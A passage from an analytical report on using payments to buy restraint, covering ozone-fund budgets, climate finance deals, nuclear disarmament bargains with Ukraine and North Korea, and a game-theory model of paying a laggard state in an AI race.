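| Money carried over from earlier years | 335 |

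The carried-over money equaled about a third of the previous budget. New Zealand and the United States complained in July 2026 that overestimates had produced a large surplus, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the new budget to match the needs identified by TEAP, the treaty's expert panel.

A surplus is a good reason to ask payers for less new money, but it does not explain why the total budget, including the surplus, is $535 million below the low end of the experts' range. To justify that gap, the payers had to argue that the experts' estimate was too high.

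They had a reasonable case. As instructed, TEAP had priced cuts from each country's baseline rather than its actual use. In the example above, it would have priced a 10 per cent cut as 13 units, even though a country using 100 units would not have to cut anything. The panel also assumed that all 19 developing countries then outside the amendment would ratify it by 2029, which it conceded was optimistic.

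Using actual consumption would create a different problem, because countries that had held their use down would qualify for less help than those that had let it grow. The HFC-23 credits had created the same perverse incentive. Several delegations opposed the change. Small countries complained separately that some costs hardly depend on how much of the chemical a country uses. Countries in the smallest category got $135,000 for the first stage of their HFC plans. TEAP found that such countries spent 30 to 60 per cent of their funding on the fixed costs of building up their systems, and more on training technicians.

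Recent spending partly supports the payers' position. The Multilateral Fund reports that its Executive Committee approved $111 million in June 2026 for work in 93 countries. The committee normally meets twice a year, so at that pace it would approve about $670 million in three years, slightly less than the new budget.

But the fund will probably have to spend faster. Developing countries must end nearly all use of HCFCs by 2030, and Group 1 must make its first cut in HFCs by 2029. In May 2026, TEAP estimated that the HCFC work would cost at least $451 million and that running the ozone offices, agencies and secretariat would cost $129 million. Paying for both would leave $115 million for HFCs, but TEAP's lowest estimate for that work was $702 million. If the other two figures are right, the HFC work would have to cost about a sixth of that estimate for the budget to be adequate. The surplus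 therefore justifies part of the reduction, but probably not all of it.

The cut also changes what recipients can expect. If unspent money leads to a smaller budget, a country has a reason to commit its grants quickly, even when careful preparation would take longer. allAfrica reported that Rwanda's environment minister asked the members for "adequate and predictable" funding, saying everything else depended on it.

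### The largest payer stops paying

The United States had provided about a quarter of the fund's money since 1991. In July 2025 Congress passed a package of spending cuts that let the White House take back much of the money set aside for the fund (Schonhardt 2025, *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*). A House bill for the following year would have ended all American funding for the treaty (Davidson 2025, *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*). By April 2026 Congress had halted the contributions altogether (Rabe 2026, *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*).

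The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns for less regulation, supported the cut. Its *Latest rescissions bill finally kills spending on 1987 Montreal Protocol* argued that the treaty had achieved its original goals, since CFC production had almost ended. That was true of CFCs, but developing countries had accepted limits on HCFCs and HFCs on the understanding that the fund would pay for those too.

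In 1990 American chemical companies helped persuade a reluctant president to pay into the fund. They and their successors made much the same argument in 2025, telling Washington that the fund created markets for American products, according to Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*. The United States stopped paying anyway, though business support may explain why it stayed in the treaty. It also kept its seat on the Executive Committee for 2026, and so helped negotiate the fund's size.

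The American refusal probably contributed to the smaller budget, because other governments were short of money and would have had to cover the gap. At the 22 per cent ceiling, the American share of the $360 million in new contributions would be about $79 million. If the United States does not pay and nobody else covers its share, the fund will have about $616 million rather than $695 million.

Rabe expects the damage to be significant but not fatal. Europe, Canada and several Asian countries have already moved away from HFCs, and the European Union cut its use by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2023. Companies in those places now sell the substitutes, so the technology no longer depends on American policy.

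### A promise of $100 billion

Governments negotiated the main climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, soon after the London bargain on ozone, and they borrowed from that bargain. The 1992 convention requires rich countries to meet agreed incremental costs, and it states that what developing countries do "will depend on the effective implementation" of the rich countries' promises of money and technology. The first Bush administration insisted in 1990 that the ozone fund should set no precedent, but within two years it accepted almost the same wording for climate.

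But the convention set no limits for developing countries, so nobody could calculate what compliance would cost. In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries chose a round number and promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. The money could come from public or private sources, and nobody defined what would count.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022. By that count, the payers met their promise two years late. But loans made up 69 per cent of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counted them at full value, although borrowers have to repay them. Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, valued loans only by their benefit to the borrower, left out spending with little connection to climate, and put the true value at no more than $35 billion.

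In 2025 governments still disagreed about whether rich countries had met the goal by 2022 (UNFCCC, 2025). The convention's secretariat reported that the delay, and the lack of an agreed definition of climate finance, had undermined some countries' trust in the negotiations. Some countries have paid the ozone fund late too, but its accounts show how much each country owes.

The successor to the $100 billion promise has a similar flaw. In Baku in November 2024, rich countries agreed to take the lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again from public and private sources. The deal, which India's delegate described as an optical illusion, also called on "all actors" to raise the total to $1.3 trillion but made no country responsible for the difference.

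### What developing countries think they are owed

Many developing countries reject the idea that climate money is a side payment. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution, and Africa about 3 per cent. Thwaites (2026), in *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*, calls it the "big injustice" of climate change that the communities that did least to cause it suffer first and worst. On this view, rich countries used up most of the atmosphere's safe capacity for emissions and owe compensation to the countries that must now develop without it.

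Rich countries have resisted this reasoning because it has no obvious limit. When they accepted a clause on climate damage in the 2015 Paris Agreement, they insisted on a statement that it provided no basis for liability or compensation. They also object that the list of countries obliged to pay, which dates from 1992, leaves out China, now the largest emitter, and wealthy Gulf states. The International Court of Justice gave countries seeking compensation some support in July 2025, when it advised that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe reparations. The opinion is not binding, and a claimant would still have to prove that the breach caused its losses.

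The disagreement affects how payments work. A payer buying restraint will offer the smallest sum that changes the recipient's behaviour and attach conditions, but a recipient that believes it is owed the money will resent the conditions and regard a loan as an insult. The Multilateral Fund mostly avoided this conflict by giving grants for costs that both sides had agreed, so each could describe the money in its own way. But its payers are now looking for ways to get money back. In 2026 the Fund's committee approved its first revolving funds for energy efficiency, worth $44 million, which will lend repayments out again.

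Rich countries have pledged little for climate harm that has already occurred, where the claim that they owe a debt is strongest. The Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which helps vulnerable countries with such harm, had $817 million in pledges by early 2026, of which only $16 million was new in 2025. These payments don't buy restraint, so the payers get only goodwill in return.

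### The Green Climate Fund

Governments created the Green Climate Fund in 2010 to be the main channel for the climate convention's money. Like the Multilateral Fund, it has a board split equally between developed and developing countries. But the Multilateral Fund has a scale that assigns each payer a share, while governments choose how much to offer the Green Climate Fund and can withdraw their offers.

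The United States pledged $3 billion to the fund in 2014 and paid $1 billion before President Obama left office. President Trump refused to pay the rest. President Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more. In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the outstanding $4 billion, and in January 2026 it left the fund. In total, the United States promised $6 billion and paid $2 billion, and each decision depended on who was president.

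IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* describes major gaps that the American withdrawal left in other funds, including from commitments already made, just as governments were supposed to be tripling what the climate funds pay out each year. Other donors have been unreliable too. Thwaites found that the Adaptation Fund, which helps countries prepare for a warmer climate, missed its $300 million target in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Biden was still in office for the first two of those years.

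The Green Climate Fund began preparing its next fundraising round in 2026. According to the Third World Network, a Saudi proposal led the board to affirm that the round would follow the principles of the convention and the Paris Agreement, which developing countries use as the basis for their claim to the money. The board member speaking for the poorest countries said that if payers really saw those countries as a priority, the separate fund for them would not be short of money.

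### South Africa's coal stations

South Africa's Just Energy Transition Partnership was an attempt at a more specific bargain. South Africa got more than four-fifths of its electricity from coal. In November 2021, France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union offered it $8.5 billion over three to five years to close coal stations early, build cleaner power stations and protect workers and towns that depended on coal. The partners expected the deal to prevent up to 1.5 billion tonnes of emissions over twenty years.

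A year later the South African government published an investment plan showing what the offer contained.

| Form of support | Approximate amount, $ million | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | 330 | 4% |
| Cheap loans | 5,300 | 63% |
| Commercial loans | 1,500 | 18% |
| Guarantees | 1,300 | 15% |

A cheap loan is worth only the interest it saves the borrower. If South Africa borrowed $1 billion for ten years at 3 per cent instead of 6 per cent, it would save $30 million a year. Those ten years of savings would be worth about $220 million today, discounted at the market rate of 6 per cent. If all the cheap loans had those terms, they would be worth about $1.2 billion. With the grants, the real transfer would be about $1.5 billion, or less than a fifth of the headline figure, not counting any benefit from the guarantees.

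The same plan estimated that the country needed $98 billion of investment over five years. The partners hoped their money would attract private investors, which was reasonable for solar and wind farms because they can sell electricity. But retraining miners and closing stations that still run earn no return, and those are the costs that make a government hesitate. Grants would have suited those costs, but few were available.

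Eskom, the state electricity company, closed the Komati station in October 2022, with a separate $497 million World Bank package to convert the site. Komati was more than sixty years old and near the end of its life, so the closure is weak evidence that the partnership changed anything. Residents lost work before new jobs arrived, and South African ministers later cited Komati as an example of how not to close a power station.

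In 2023 South Africa had power cuts on more than 300 days. That made any station that could still generate worth much more to the government than the partners had offered for closing it. In 2024 Eskom put off closing three other stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, until 2030. The agreement set no dated limit for each station, and South Africa would not automatically lose an instalment if a station stayed open. Under its CFC agreement, China would automatically have lost an instalment if it had missed a limit.

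The United States left both the partnership and the loss and damage fund in March 2025, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration withdraws from two major global climate programs*. Other countries had since joined the partnership and raised the total to $13.8 billion, so the American exit removed only about $1 billion, nearly all of it possible commercial investment, and the other partners stayed. Eskom had delayed the closures almost a year earlier, so the exit cannot have caused the delay. It may still make other governments warier of such deals, since the United States also left the partnerships with Indonesia and Vietnam.

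### Paying Brazil for forest already saved

The Amazon Fund avoids the risk of paying for promises that are not kept, because Brazil may collect donations only for reductions in deforestation that have already happened. Brazil set up the fund in 2008, and the country's state development bank manages it. Norway, by far the largest donor, had given about $1.2 billion by 2018.

The fund compares each year's forest loss, measured by satellite, with the average over an earlier ten-year period, and updates that average every five years. At first, it assumed that a hectare of forest holds 100 tonnes of carbon, which becomes 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. It valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at $5. The table applies those assumptions to three years, each ending in July.

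| Year | Baseline, square km | Forest cleared, square km | Most Brazil could collect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 19,600 | 7,500 | $2.2 billion |
| 2012 | 16,500 | 4,600 | $2.2 billion |
| 2019 | 8,100 | 10,100 | Nothing |

Donors never came close to these ceilings. From 2006 to 2015 Brazil prevented roughly 3.6 billion tonnes of emissions by this measure, and by 2018 it had received about 35 cents per tonne. Unlike the owners of HFC-23 plants, Brazil could not sell its results as credits, so nobody else gained permission to pollute from the donors' payments.

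Most of the reduction probably had causes other than the payments, so the payers probably got less of a bargain than the full reduction would suggest. Annual clearing fell from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, and almost two-thirds of that fall came before the fund existed. Brazil had created reserves, stepped up policing and restricted credit to farms that broke the law. The fund later helped pay for monitoring, fire-fighting and land registration, which may have made the gains last longer.

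President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, wanted more farming and mining in the Amazon. His government abolished the fund's governing committees and dismissed the head of the agency that measured deforestation after disputing its figures. Norway and Germany suspended their payments. Bolsonaro told Germany to take its money and reforest its own country. Clearing rose to 13,000 square kilometres in 2021.

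Because the donors paid only after results, they could withhold money once Brazil stopped protecting the forest, and they did. But this arrangement gave them little influence over a president who did not want the money. Brazil's soya exports alone earned more than $25 billion in 2019, about twenty times what the fund had received in a decade. Much of that soya grew outside the Amazon, but the payments were still small compared with the farming interests they had to outweigh.

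President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the Amazon Fund on his first day in office in January 2023, and Norway and Germany resumed their support. Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell to about 5,800 square kilometres in the year to July 2025. Lula had campaigned on protecting the forest, so the money again helped a government do what it already intended. The revival also brought another unreliable pledge, from President Biden, who promised $500 million over five years but had committed only $100 million by the end of his term.

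### Why the results differed

Cost is the most obvious difference. The Multilateral Fund has approved $4.5 billion in its entire history, while South Africa's plan for its transition needed more than twenty times as much in five years. A rich country's finance ministry can overlook its share of the Fund's spending, but it would have to defend its share of a plan like South Africa's to voters every year.

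Substitutes reduced the cost of giving up HFCs and gave some companies a reason to want the limits. Rabe traces much of the ozone treaty's success to divisions within the chemical industry, where firms with patents on newer coolants stood to profit from a ban on older ones. Solar and wind companies have a similar interest in ending coal, but they cannot offer miners the same jobs in the same towns. No comparable substitute exists for clearing the Amazon, because the only alternative for a farmer who wants more land is land elsewhere.

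Limits are easier to enforce when fewer people have to change what they do. TEAP's budget for preparing cuts in HFC production lists only two developing countries, China and India, and officials can inspect a few chemical plants and count imports at the border. Power stations are also easy to count, but the people whose livelihoods depend on them are not. In the Amazon, hundreds of thousands of landholders can each decide to clear a field. The Amazon Fund did not pay most of them, so they had no payment to lose by cutting down trees.

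HFCs had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Comparing two treaties helps to isolate the effect of clear obligations. The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs from 1997 but set no limits for developing countries, and use there kept growing quickly. Under the Kigali Amendment, the same countries accepted dated limits on the same gases, and use has begun to fall. Substitutes had also improved by then, so the obligations cannot explain the whole decline. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, lets each government choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it, so it is difficult to define what restraint a payer would be buying.

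One country stopped funding both the Kigali Amendment and the wider climate regime, but this has so far done less harm to the Kigali Amendment. The Multilateral Fund had a surplus and modest costs, and its recipients had already passed laws and begun converting factories. A government deciding whether to close a working coal station is in a weaker position, because it would give up the electricity first and then rely on foreign legislatures to keep paying for years.

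## Can payments persuade states to give up nuclear weapons programmes?

Payments have helped persuade states to give up nuclear weapons, or to stop making material for them, but the deals have not always lasted. By 1996 Ukraine had sent all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel, debt relief, help with dismantling and promises about its security. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, but it secretly worked on another way to make a bomb, and the deal collapsed in 2002.

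A factory that gives up CFCs can switch to a substitute product, but a state that gives up nuclear weapons has no full substitute for their power to deter or intimidate its enemies. The nearest is the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which may not come when the state needs it. A government may give up the weapons for very little if it feels safe, but may refuse any sum if it expects an invasion.

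The payment can also be dangerous. Payers have often offered civilian nuclear technology, and the reactors and skills involved can help a country build a bomb.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament, and Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

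*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) treats the NPT as a real example of the bargain in its formal model, in which a leader shares some technology and a laggard gives up the most dangerous kind. By the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence thought could soon build a bomb, refused to accept permanent inferiority without getting something in return. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967 onward, and the final text included a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

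The historian Swango rejects this reading, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge. He argues that in ratifying the treaty, the United States did not commit to helping states that gave up weapons, and that it also shared technology with countries outside the treaty. H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Forum 8* (2015), a review of newer historical work, also finds the familiar bargain story too simple. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a related argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

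Swango's second point matters most for judging the payment, because an offer of reactors gives a country no reason to join if it can get them without joining. The offer became an inducement only after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Stafford and Trager cite research by Gibbons which found that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to sign.

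### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. In a later post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gave the example of Iran, which secretly practised separating plutonium from 1988 to 1992, using fuel pellets irradiated in its US-supplied research reactor in Tehran.

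Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek weapons. He compared the chance that countries with and without power stations would start a weapons programme in any given year from 1954 to 2000. The last column shows the number of programmes that his percentages imply.

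| Country's power reactors | Chance per year | Programmes started |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |

The last row seems to give Fuhrmann only weak support, because it rests on four programmes. If reactors made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. When Miller allowed for differences in wealth, industry and security threats, he found no clear effect in any of his nine models, and in seven the estimated effect was a slightly lower risk. With so few cases, his tests could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

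The two researchers also classify some important countries differently. Miller lists seven that sought weapons without a nuclear energy programme. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) had signed agreements on nuclear power at some point but never began building a power reactor. If the agreements came before the weapons efforts, these countries support Fuhrmann's claim that help is risky. Miller instead counts them as evidence that power stations are not the cause.

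Other critics replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked the spread of weapons to a narrower category of "sensitive" nuclear assistance. Causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help.

Miller argues that civilian nuclear programmes make cheating easier to detect and more damaging for the country that cheats, though he accepts that they also make it technically easier to build weapons. International Security's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of his research, explains that most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which countries usually import from a few suppliers. A country that depends on those reactors for electricity has a lot to lose if the suppliers stop selling. Miller thinks this threat helps explain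 why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

This suggests that help is safer for the payer when it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier, because a supplier can stop sending fuel to a power station but cannot take back the training it has given scientists.

The treaty as a whole may have worked better than its critics expected. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But countries choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb lose nothing by signing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by comparing members with otherwise similar non-members. They estimated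 that members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing weapons in a given year, against 6.65 per cent for non-members. The correction cannot be complete, because governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Of the thirteen statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

### Paying before a programme begins

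The NPT allows its members to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from used fuel if inspectors can monitor the work. Both processes can also produce material for the core of a bomb. In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) proposes that the United States offer its allies packages of political, economic and military help in return for giving up these technologies. He thinks such offers are likely to work only before a country has built the facilities, because a working plant is much harder to trade away. He sees some hope for a deal with Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but little for one with Japan or South Korea.

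Volpe also warns of moral hazard, meaning that rewarding restraint may encourage others to threaten to misbehave. If one ally receives a generous package for giving up enrichment, another may announce an interest in enrichment to get the same. The HFC-23 credits created a similar perverse incentive, but here a country can claim the payment without building anything.

Competition among nuclear suppliers also weakens the position of a state trying to buy restraint. The United States persuaded the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan to renounce enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear trade, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted. Miller advises against demanding this promise, because customers can turn to Russia and other suppliers that do not require it. The United States would then lose the sale and its later influence over the customer.

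### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine, lists about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles, 44 bombers and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical weapons.

Ukraine only partly controlled the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia and Ukraine both said that launching a missile required orders from the Russian military headquarters and the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain sole control of the missiles, but they tended to dismiss Russian warnings that it was trying to. In autumn 1993 they discovered that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads. Russia had removed the firing devices from those warheads, so Ukraine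 could not readily use them.

Keeping the weapons would also have been expensive. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers and diplomats spent a day examining what a national nuclear force would need. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s, and Ukraine had no test site and no means of replacing the warheads. A new nuclear infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. The government accepted that it had to give up the weapons, but it did not publish the review, perhaps because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

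Ukraine had already weakened its bargaining position when it let Russia remove all the tactical nuclear weapons by May 1992, before anyone had agreed to pay for them. It then spent two years demanding compensation.

### What Ukraine received

In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a joint statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them and return uranium of equivalent value as fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. It also advanced Russia $60 million, because the Russian atomic ministry could not afford to start making the fuel.

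In a private letter, Russia's president also promised to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons. The two countries later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. Russia wanted to keep this secret in case other former Soviet republics asked for the same.

The exchange took place in stages. Within ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads. After that, the exchange followed monthly schedules. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia take the warheads apart. Either side could stop if the other fell behind, and a dispute over the debt nearly halted the final shipments in May 1996. The last two trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

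The Ukrainian parliament's votes suggest that the terms made a difference. In November 1993 it approved the arms reduction treaty on conditions that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of the warheads. In February 1994, three weeks after the Moscow statement, it approved the treaty without those conditions by 260 votes to 3. But Ukraine had reasons besides the payments to agree. It feared isolation from the West, and ultranationalists had just done well in Russia's elections. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had fewer weapons and easier relations with Russia, had agreed to give theirs up much sooner.

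### Promises about security

Ukraine had asked for a treaty guaranteeing its security. The United States refused, because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval and might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine, as it must its NATO allies. American officials instead restated promises that the United States had already made to other states. According to Pifer, they insisted on the word "assurance" rather than "guarantee". Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word meant only "assurance".

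The Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed in December 1994, contained these assurances. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They would consult if a dispute arose, but none of them promised to fight for Ukraine.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. When Ukraine called for consultations, Russia refused to take part. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but they did not send troops to fight.

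In 2011 Pifer called the agreement a diplomatic success and recalled that few people in the 1990s had seen a risk of a major war. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer did, arguing in 1993 that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter Russia. After 2022 many Ukrainians came to see the deal as a mistake. Bill Clinton, who had signed it, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to disarm.

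It is doubtful that Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal. The country would have had to take full control of the weapons and replace ageing warheads without Western help, and Russia might have attacked in the meantime. Russia's invasions show that the security assurances failed, but not that keeping the weapons would have been safer.

The fuel and debt relief worked better than the security assurances because the two sides could exchange them for warheads step by step. Ukraine would need security for decades after it had handed over the last warheads, when it had nothing left to withhold. Russia, the country most likely to attack Ukraine, was also one of the countries that had promised not to.

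### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but announced in 1993 that it would leave, after inspectors found signs that it had understated its plutonium production. It suspended its withdrawal, but in spring 1994 it removed about 8,000 used fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States considered bombing the site, then negotiated the Agreed Framework, which the two countries signed that October.

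| North Korea would | The United States would |
| --- | --- |
| Freeze its reactor, its plutonium separation plant and work on two larger reactors | Arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year |
| Store the fuel rods under inspection | Organise the building of two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003 |
| Stay in the NPT and eventually account for its past production | Move towards normal political and economic relations |
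| Dismantle the frozen plants by the time the new reactors were complete | Give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons |

A light-water reactor also produces plutonium, so the payers were offering North Korea another way to make the material they wanted it to stop making. But the reactors would need imported fuel, and North Korea had to satisfy the inspectors before it received the key nuclear parts. These were the most valuable part of the payment, and the payers could hold them back until late in the deal.

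The plutonium freeze worked. Until December 2002, inspectors remained at Yongbyon and the spent fuel rods stayed in storage. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. American officials estimated that without the freeze, the country could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

Fuel oil shipments often fell behind schedule because Congress was reluctant to pay for them. South Korea and Japan were to cover most of the reactors' cost of about $4.6 billion, but disputes over money, North Korea's submarine incursion into South Korea in 1996 and its missile test in 1998 slowed the work. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, so Miller's data show North Korea with power reactors under construction only briefly, in the early 2000s.

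Meanwhile, North Korea had been buying equipment to enrich uranium, with help from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and said it admitted to a programme, but North Korea later denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and restarted its reactor. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

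### Who broke the agreement?

In the American account, North Korea cheated. The Agreed Framework committed it to carry out a 1992 declaration in which it and South Korea had renounced uranium enrichment. North Korea had pursued enrichment since at least the late 1990s, while it was still receiving oil and before President George W. Bush took office. The programme existed by 2010, when North Korea showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

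North Korea's complaints begin with the payments, because the reactors were years late, most American sanctions stayed in place until 2000, and the two countries had not established normal relations. In January 2002 President Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review named it as a possible nuclear target. North Korea said this broke the American promise of assurances against nuclear attack. North Korea's defenders add that the freeze itself listed only plutonium facilities.

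The secret programme was the more serious breach because it undermined the purpose of the deal, whereas the payers were late but still building the promised reactors. North Korea may never have intended to give up the bomb, or it may have wanted insurance in case the payers did not deliver. The programme's timing fits both explanations, since the delays had begun by the late 1990s.

When the United States stopped the oil over North Korea's less advanced enrichment programme, it also lost the freeze on the plutonium programme, which could produce a bomb sooner. The freeze had been certain, and inspectors had been watching it. But in 2007 American intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that North Korea had been pursuing enrichment on a scale that could supply weapons.

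### Why the results differed

| | NPT members | Ukraine | North Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could the payers stop paying? | Yes, by cutting off fuel and equipment | Yes, until the last warheads left | Yes, at any time |
| Could the recipient restart? | Some could, given years | Not with the weapons it had given up | Yes, within months |
| Could others see compliance? | Well at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | Yes, by counting warheads | Well for plutonium, poorly for uranium |
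| Was security part of the price? | Not in the treaty, but some had powerful allies | Yes, as assurances without a duty to defend | Yes, as a promise of assurances |

North Korea could restart its nuclear programme if the payers failed to deliver, which protected it but meant that the payers had bought only a pause. Ukraine disarmed permanently, which suited the payers but left Ukraine dependent on their good faith. Neither arrangement is safe for both sides. Exchanging goods in small steps reduces the risk, but it cannot help with a promise that must hold long after the final step.

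A threat to stop paying is more effective when the recipient needs the payment more. South Korea and Japan rely on nuclear power, and they trade heavily with the countries that could punish them. North Korea was already poor and isolated, and it could survive without the oil.

Another weakness was that inspectors in North Korea could watch only the plants they knew about. The centrifuges used in its uranium programme fit in an ordinary-looking building and are much easier to hide than a reactor. The CFC-11 case later revealed the same weakness in the ozone fund's checks.

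Security probably mattered most. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States and American troops on their soil, so an attack on either would involve American forces from the start. Ukraine and Libya had neither. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. After Libya and Ukraine, a government that fears attack is likely to demand much stronger protection before it gives up a nuclear programme, and few countries are willing to provide it.

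## What does game theory say about paying a laggard in a technology race?

A laggard that agreed to stop racing in return for payment would risk the leader pulling further ahead and then ending the payments. Ukraine took a similar risk when it handed over its last nuclear warheads in 1996, after which it had only promises to rely on. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because both know that one will later gain by breaking it. Game theory suggests that a leader can sometimes avoid the problem by paying in technology instead of money. But such deals are fragile, and the size of the leader's lead can determine whether they hold.

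### The Stafford and Trager model

Stafford and Trager had AI in mind when they modelled the nuclear bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. The paper is a July 2022 draft marked preliminary. GovAI, the research centre that released it, lists it as a journal article on its page *International institutions and agreements*, but no journal version or later draft seems to have appeared. Some of the paper's results are proofs and others come from computed examples, so they show what can happen in such a race more than what is likely to happen.

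In the model, two states hold stocks of AI knowledge, and one leads by some number of discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery brings a steady income. The states split the income from knowledge they both have, and the leader keeps all the income from knowledge only it has.

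Any discovery that is new to both states may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. Once one state makes that breakthrough, it receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss in every later period, and neither has any further moves.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both states race from then on. The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

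### Why cash can fail where technology holds

If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and go back to racing, and no court can make it pay the money back.

Regular payments fail for a different reason. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows. If a laggard five discoveries behind would give up even without being paid, the leader will stop paying when the gap reaches five. At a gap of four, the laggard knows the payments will end with the leader's next discovery, so it does better to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at a gap of four either. The same reasoning applies at three and at two, so the deal never starts.

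This unravelling is most likely when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough that the laggard is content to take them.

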